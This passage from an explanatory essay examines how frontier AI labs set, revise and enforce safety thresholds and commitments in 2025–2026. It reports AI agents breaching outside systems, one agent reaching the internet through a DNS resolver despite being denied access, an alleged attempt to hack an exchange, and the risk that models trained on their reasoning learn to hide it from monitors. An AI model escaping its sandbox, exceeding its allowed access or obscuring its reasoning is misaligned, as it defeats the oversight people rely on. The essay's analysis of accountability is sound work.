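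The thresholds for danger itself were mostly defined in words, not numbers. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model reached ASL-3 if, for example, it could substantially increase the risk of a catastrophic attack. Anthropic promised to pause training if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place, and to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model. Later versions of its policy left out the promise about ASL-4. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic decided that ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders, and eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. In February 2026, it dropped the promise to pause unilaterally.

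OpenAI's first framework rated models low, medium, high or critical in four areas, and barred the release of any model still above medium after safeguards. Several models reached medium for persuasion, one step below the level that would have blocked their release. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, saying it would handle the problem through its other rules. It also reserved the right to lower its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

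Google DeepMind did the opposite on persuasion, adding a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. But it too had warned that its actions might depend on whether the rest of the field did the same.

### Why the companies changed their thresholds

Kaplan explained Anthropic's decision in February 2026 by saying that stopping training while competitors raced ahead would help no one. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and a company willing to slow down only if others do has good reason to make its promise conditional. But each company decides for itself whether a rival has behaved badly enough to release it from its promise, so one company's lapse can give all the others an excuse.

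Critics think the companies move their boundaries when models get close to crossing them. Some also argue that each ignored boundary makes the next one less useful, because the public gets used to seeing boundaries crossed. Others reply that changing a boundary is itself a warning, and that the real problem is the lack of enforcement.

The timing supports the critics, but it could also be innocent, since companies are most likely to discover a policy's flaws when they have to apply it. If that were the only reason for the last-minute changes, we would expect them to make the policies stricter about as often as looser.

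The record does not clearly favour either numerical or categorical boundaries. Two companies dropped their numerical testing intervals and a third lengthened its own, but Anthropic also abandoned its promise to pause, which was categorical. The abandoned promises had all been growing more burdensome to keep. This fits the view that a developer's interests matter more than the wording of its promises.

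### A threshold that 16 people had to judge

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, roughly the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. The model did so well on most of the automated tests that the tests could no longer rule this out. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff about whether the model, given better tools, could probably replace such a researcher within three months.

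Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic went back to the five who had said yes, because some of their other answers seemed inconsistent with this one. It concluded that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model, and reported that none of the 16 believed the threshold had been reached. Anthropic did not report going back to the other 11, and a follow-up limited to people who said yes can reduce the number of yes answers but not increase it.

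Anthropic's staff could not reliably answer "Can it replace a researcher?", although the question sounds like it marks a difference in kind. In the original survey, anyone who said yes would have found that only 4 of the other 15 respondents (27%) agreed, far below the two-thirds that a witness needs in Hoffman and colleagues' example. An employee who thought Anthropic had crossed its own line would therefore have had good reason to keep quiet.

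Anthropic expected such judgements to become "substantially more ambiguous". It also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. This report was the main extra step its policy required for models above the threshold, so whether the model had crossed the threshold mattered less.

### When nobody could rule out danger

Companies have several times treated a model as if it had crossed a threshold because they could not show that it hadn't.

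| Model | Threshold | What the company concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4** (May 2025) | ASL-3, for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons | It could not rule out the danger | Applied ASL-3 safeguards |
| **ChatGPT agent** (July 2025) | High, for biology | It had no definitive evidence that the model would help a novice | Applied the safeguards for high |
| **Gemini 2.5 Deep Think** (August 2025) | Google DeepMind's level for help with such weapons | The model had reached an early-warning mark set below that level | Added safeguards as a precaution |
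| **Astra** (August 2026) | Critical, for cybersecurity | The model "may meet" the threshold | Paused some training for two weeks and tightened security |

The first three cases are encouraging. When the evidence was unclear, each company chose the stricter side, and none seems to have suffered for it commercially. But each company could comply and still release its model by adding safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous questions.

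Astra was a harder test, because OpenAI had promised to halt development of a critical model until its controls were good enough. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) dates OpenAI's finding that Astra might be critical to August 7. The company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, but it continued some training and testing of Astra under its strictest security rules. By September 11 it had launched GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI could say that its controls had improved enough and critics could say that it had never really halted, but neither could prove it, because the company had said only that Astra "may" be critical. OpenAI also announced that it would revise the framework.

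Four cases are too few to prove anything, but they suggest that, when in doubt, developers are more willing to choose the safer option if it means adding a filter than if it means stopping.

The same document describes a better way to handle doubt on a small scale. If OpenAI's monitoring system flags what looks like a serious security violation during training, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The 30-minute limit is arbitrary, but with a default set in advance for unresolved cases, staff can pause without waiting for colleagues to agree that something is wrong.

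Without such a rule, ambiguous wording tends to help the company. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model that OpenAI had rated high for cybersecurity without the protections against misaligned behaviour that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those protections only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. By then, Californian law required large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so whether OpenAI had broken the law could depend on the meaning of one sentence.

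### Late reports and missed dates

The 2023 commitments called for a report on every significant public release. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, describing the release as experimental, and published a safety report about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promises, while Google said it was keeping them. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying it was not a frontier model. Both companies disputed whether the norm covered the model in question, without openly rejecting the norm itself. This would have been harder to dispute if the commitment had said "before anyone outside the company can use the model".

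xAI's promise was easier to check. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and said it would finish a revised version within three months. The deadline passed on May 10, and outsiders could see at once that xAI had missed it. It published the framework in August. An exact date evidently did not make the company punctual, though it did leave it without an excuse.

In July 2025 xAI also released its model Grok 4 without a safety report. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly called this irresponsible, and xAI published a report the following month. It is hard to know whether the criticism prompted it. But researchers risk little by speaking out alone against a rival, unlike against their own employer, so rivals' staff may be better placed to enforce this sort of norm.

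### Training that reached a model's reasoning

Monitoring a model's written reasoning works less well if developers reward or punish that reasoning during training, because the model may learn to write harmless-looking thoughts without behaving any better. Many researchers therefore want developers to follow an all-or-none rule against rewarding or punishing the reasoning.

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had broken this rule by accident. A technical error had exposed Claude Mythos Preview's written reasoning to the training signal in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The same error had affected two earlier models. Outside researchers criticised Anthropic's checks, but there is no public sign that other companies took the error as permission to train on reasoning deliberately.

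Like the leaks from underground nuclear tests, the error gave Anthropic little that it wanted, but its effects on a model may last, whereas leaked debris soon disperses. Even an all-or-none rule needs some plan for accidents. Nobody had agreed on a tolerance beforehand, so there was no way to say whether 8% was a slight breach or a serious one.

### OpenAI's September pause

The norm against letting test agents into other people's systems is also based on a difference in kind, and OpenAI has breached it many times. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed dozens of other incidents, some of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia. It announced new controls on August 18, after its two-week pause.

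On September 20, an OpenAI agent escaped again. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI was testing the agent on a search task and had not meant to give it internet access. The agent found that it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that looks up the numerical addresses of websites, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. This was far less serious than attacking another company, but it crossed the same boundary.

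OpenAI published a technical report five days later and said it had stopped training and running its most capable models. It promised not to resume training until it had confirmed the gap was closed and tested the system further. On September 28 it delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

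This norm has held up fairly well, judging by the usual signs of erosion. Breaches were frequent, but OpenAI reacted at least as strongly to a minor one in September as to a major one in July. Schelling would probably point out that an agent either reached the internet without permission or did not, so nobody had to argue about how much access was too much.

There are other explanations, though. Hacking is against the law, and OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders were also watching. Kahn reports that the research firm Transluce had found evidence that an OpenAI agent tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. OpenAI had not yet commented on this.

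OpenAI may also have given up less by pausing than it seemed to. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on September 11 that the company was so short of compute that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Chips that are not training models can serve customers. The escape on September 20 explains the timing of the pause much better than the shortage does, but the shortage may have made the decision easier.

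The condition for ending the pause was much less exact than the line that triggered it. OpenAI said it would resume when it was "confident" that it had additional safeguards, and it decided for itself when that was true. It restarted training on October 1, eleven days after the escape, the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*. By then it had barred internet access for frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. But the day before OpenAI announced the restart, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, said they had found several new weaknesses in its internal systems.

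Those weaknesses may have been minor, and OpenAI may have been right to resume. Outsiders could not judge, because the company had never said how many weaknesses, or how serious, would stop it from resuming. If it had promised to wait until outside testers had spent 14 days trying and failing to break out, anyone could have asked the testers whether it had kept its promise.

### The Joint Commitment of September 29

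While OpenAI's training was on hold, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Duball describes its four points in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies would use "robust internal controls" to monitor what their models can do and how well aligned they are. They would give the staff in charge enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems. Independent assessors would evaluate the controls, and a committee of each company's board would review reports on them.

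The agreement has no penalties. House Speaker Mike Johnson called it "a statement of principles", and President Trump said that the companies would "be policing each other" because their businesses were at stake (both quoted in Scribner, Mills and Curi 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). They may not, because rivals have their own reasons to race and Nvidia would be policing its own customers.

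Supporters of the Joint Commitment on Frontier AI see it mainly as a beginning. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that it was a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes it as a step towards a standard for self-regulation but says it leaves questions unanswered. The commitment also leaves room for a later federal law, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

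There is also a case for vague wording. Johnson said technological progress had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete. A figure for compute could go out of date just as quickly, while a requirement for "robust" controls can become stricter as models improve. Six competitors could also agree on general principles much sooner than on numbers.

Critics object to companies interpreting those principles for themselves. Wheeler (2026) argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Basu sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thinks only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race will reduce the danger.

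The political theory in Rost (2026), *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, helps to locate the gap. Holding someone accountable takes information about what they did, a competent body that can make them justify it, and the power to impose consequences. Outside assessments under the Joint Commitment could supply the information. The board committee could demand a justification, but it belongs to the company it is judging, and nobody has a defined power to impose consequences. Of six ways of governing AI that Rost compares, voluntary commitments by frontier labs have the weakest design. (The ratings are one person's judgement, and Rost cautions that the sample cannot separate the effects of weak design from those of more capable AI.)

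The signatories committed to one rule based on a clear difference in kind, that models should not hack other people's systems. An OpenAI agent had sent its questions through the DNS resolver nine days earlier, so the signatories all knew what a breach looked like. The rest of the agreement would be much harder to enforce. If one company's assessor considers weekly reviews of its agents robust and another's insists on a 30-minute alarm, both companies can pass, and a researcher who thinks weekly reviews are reckless cannot point to any sentence the first company has broken.
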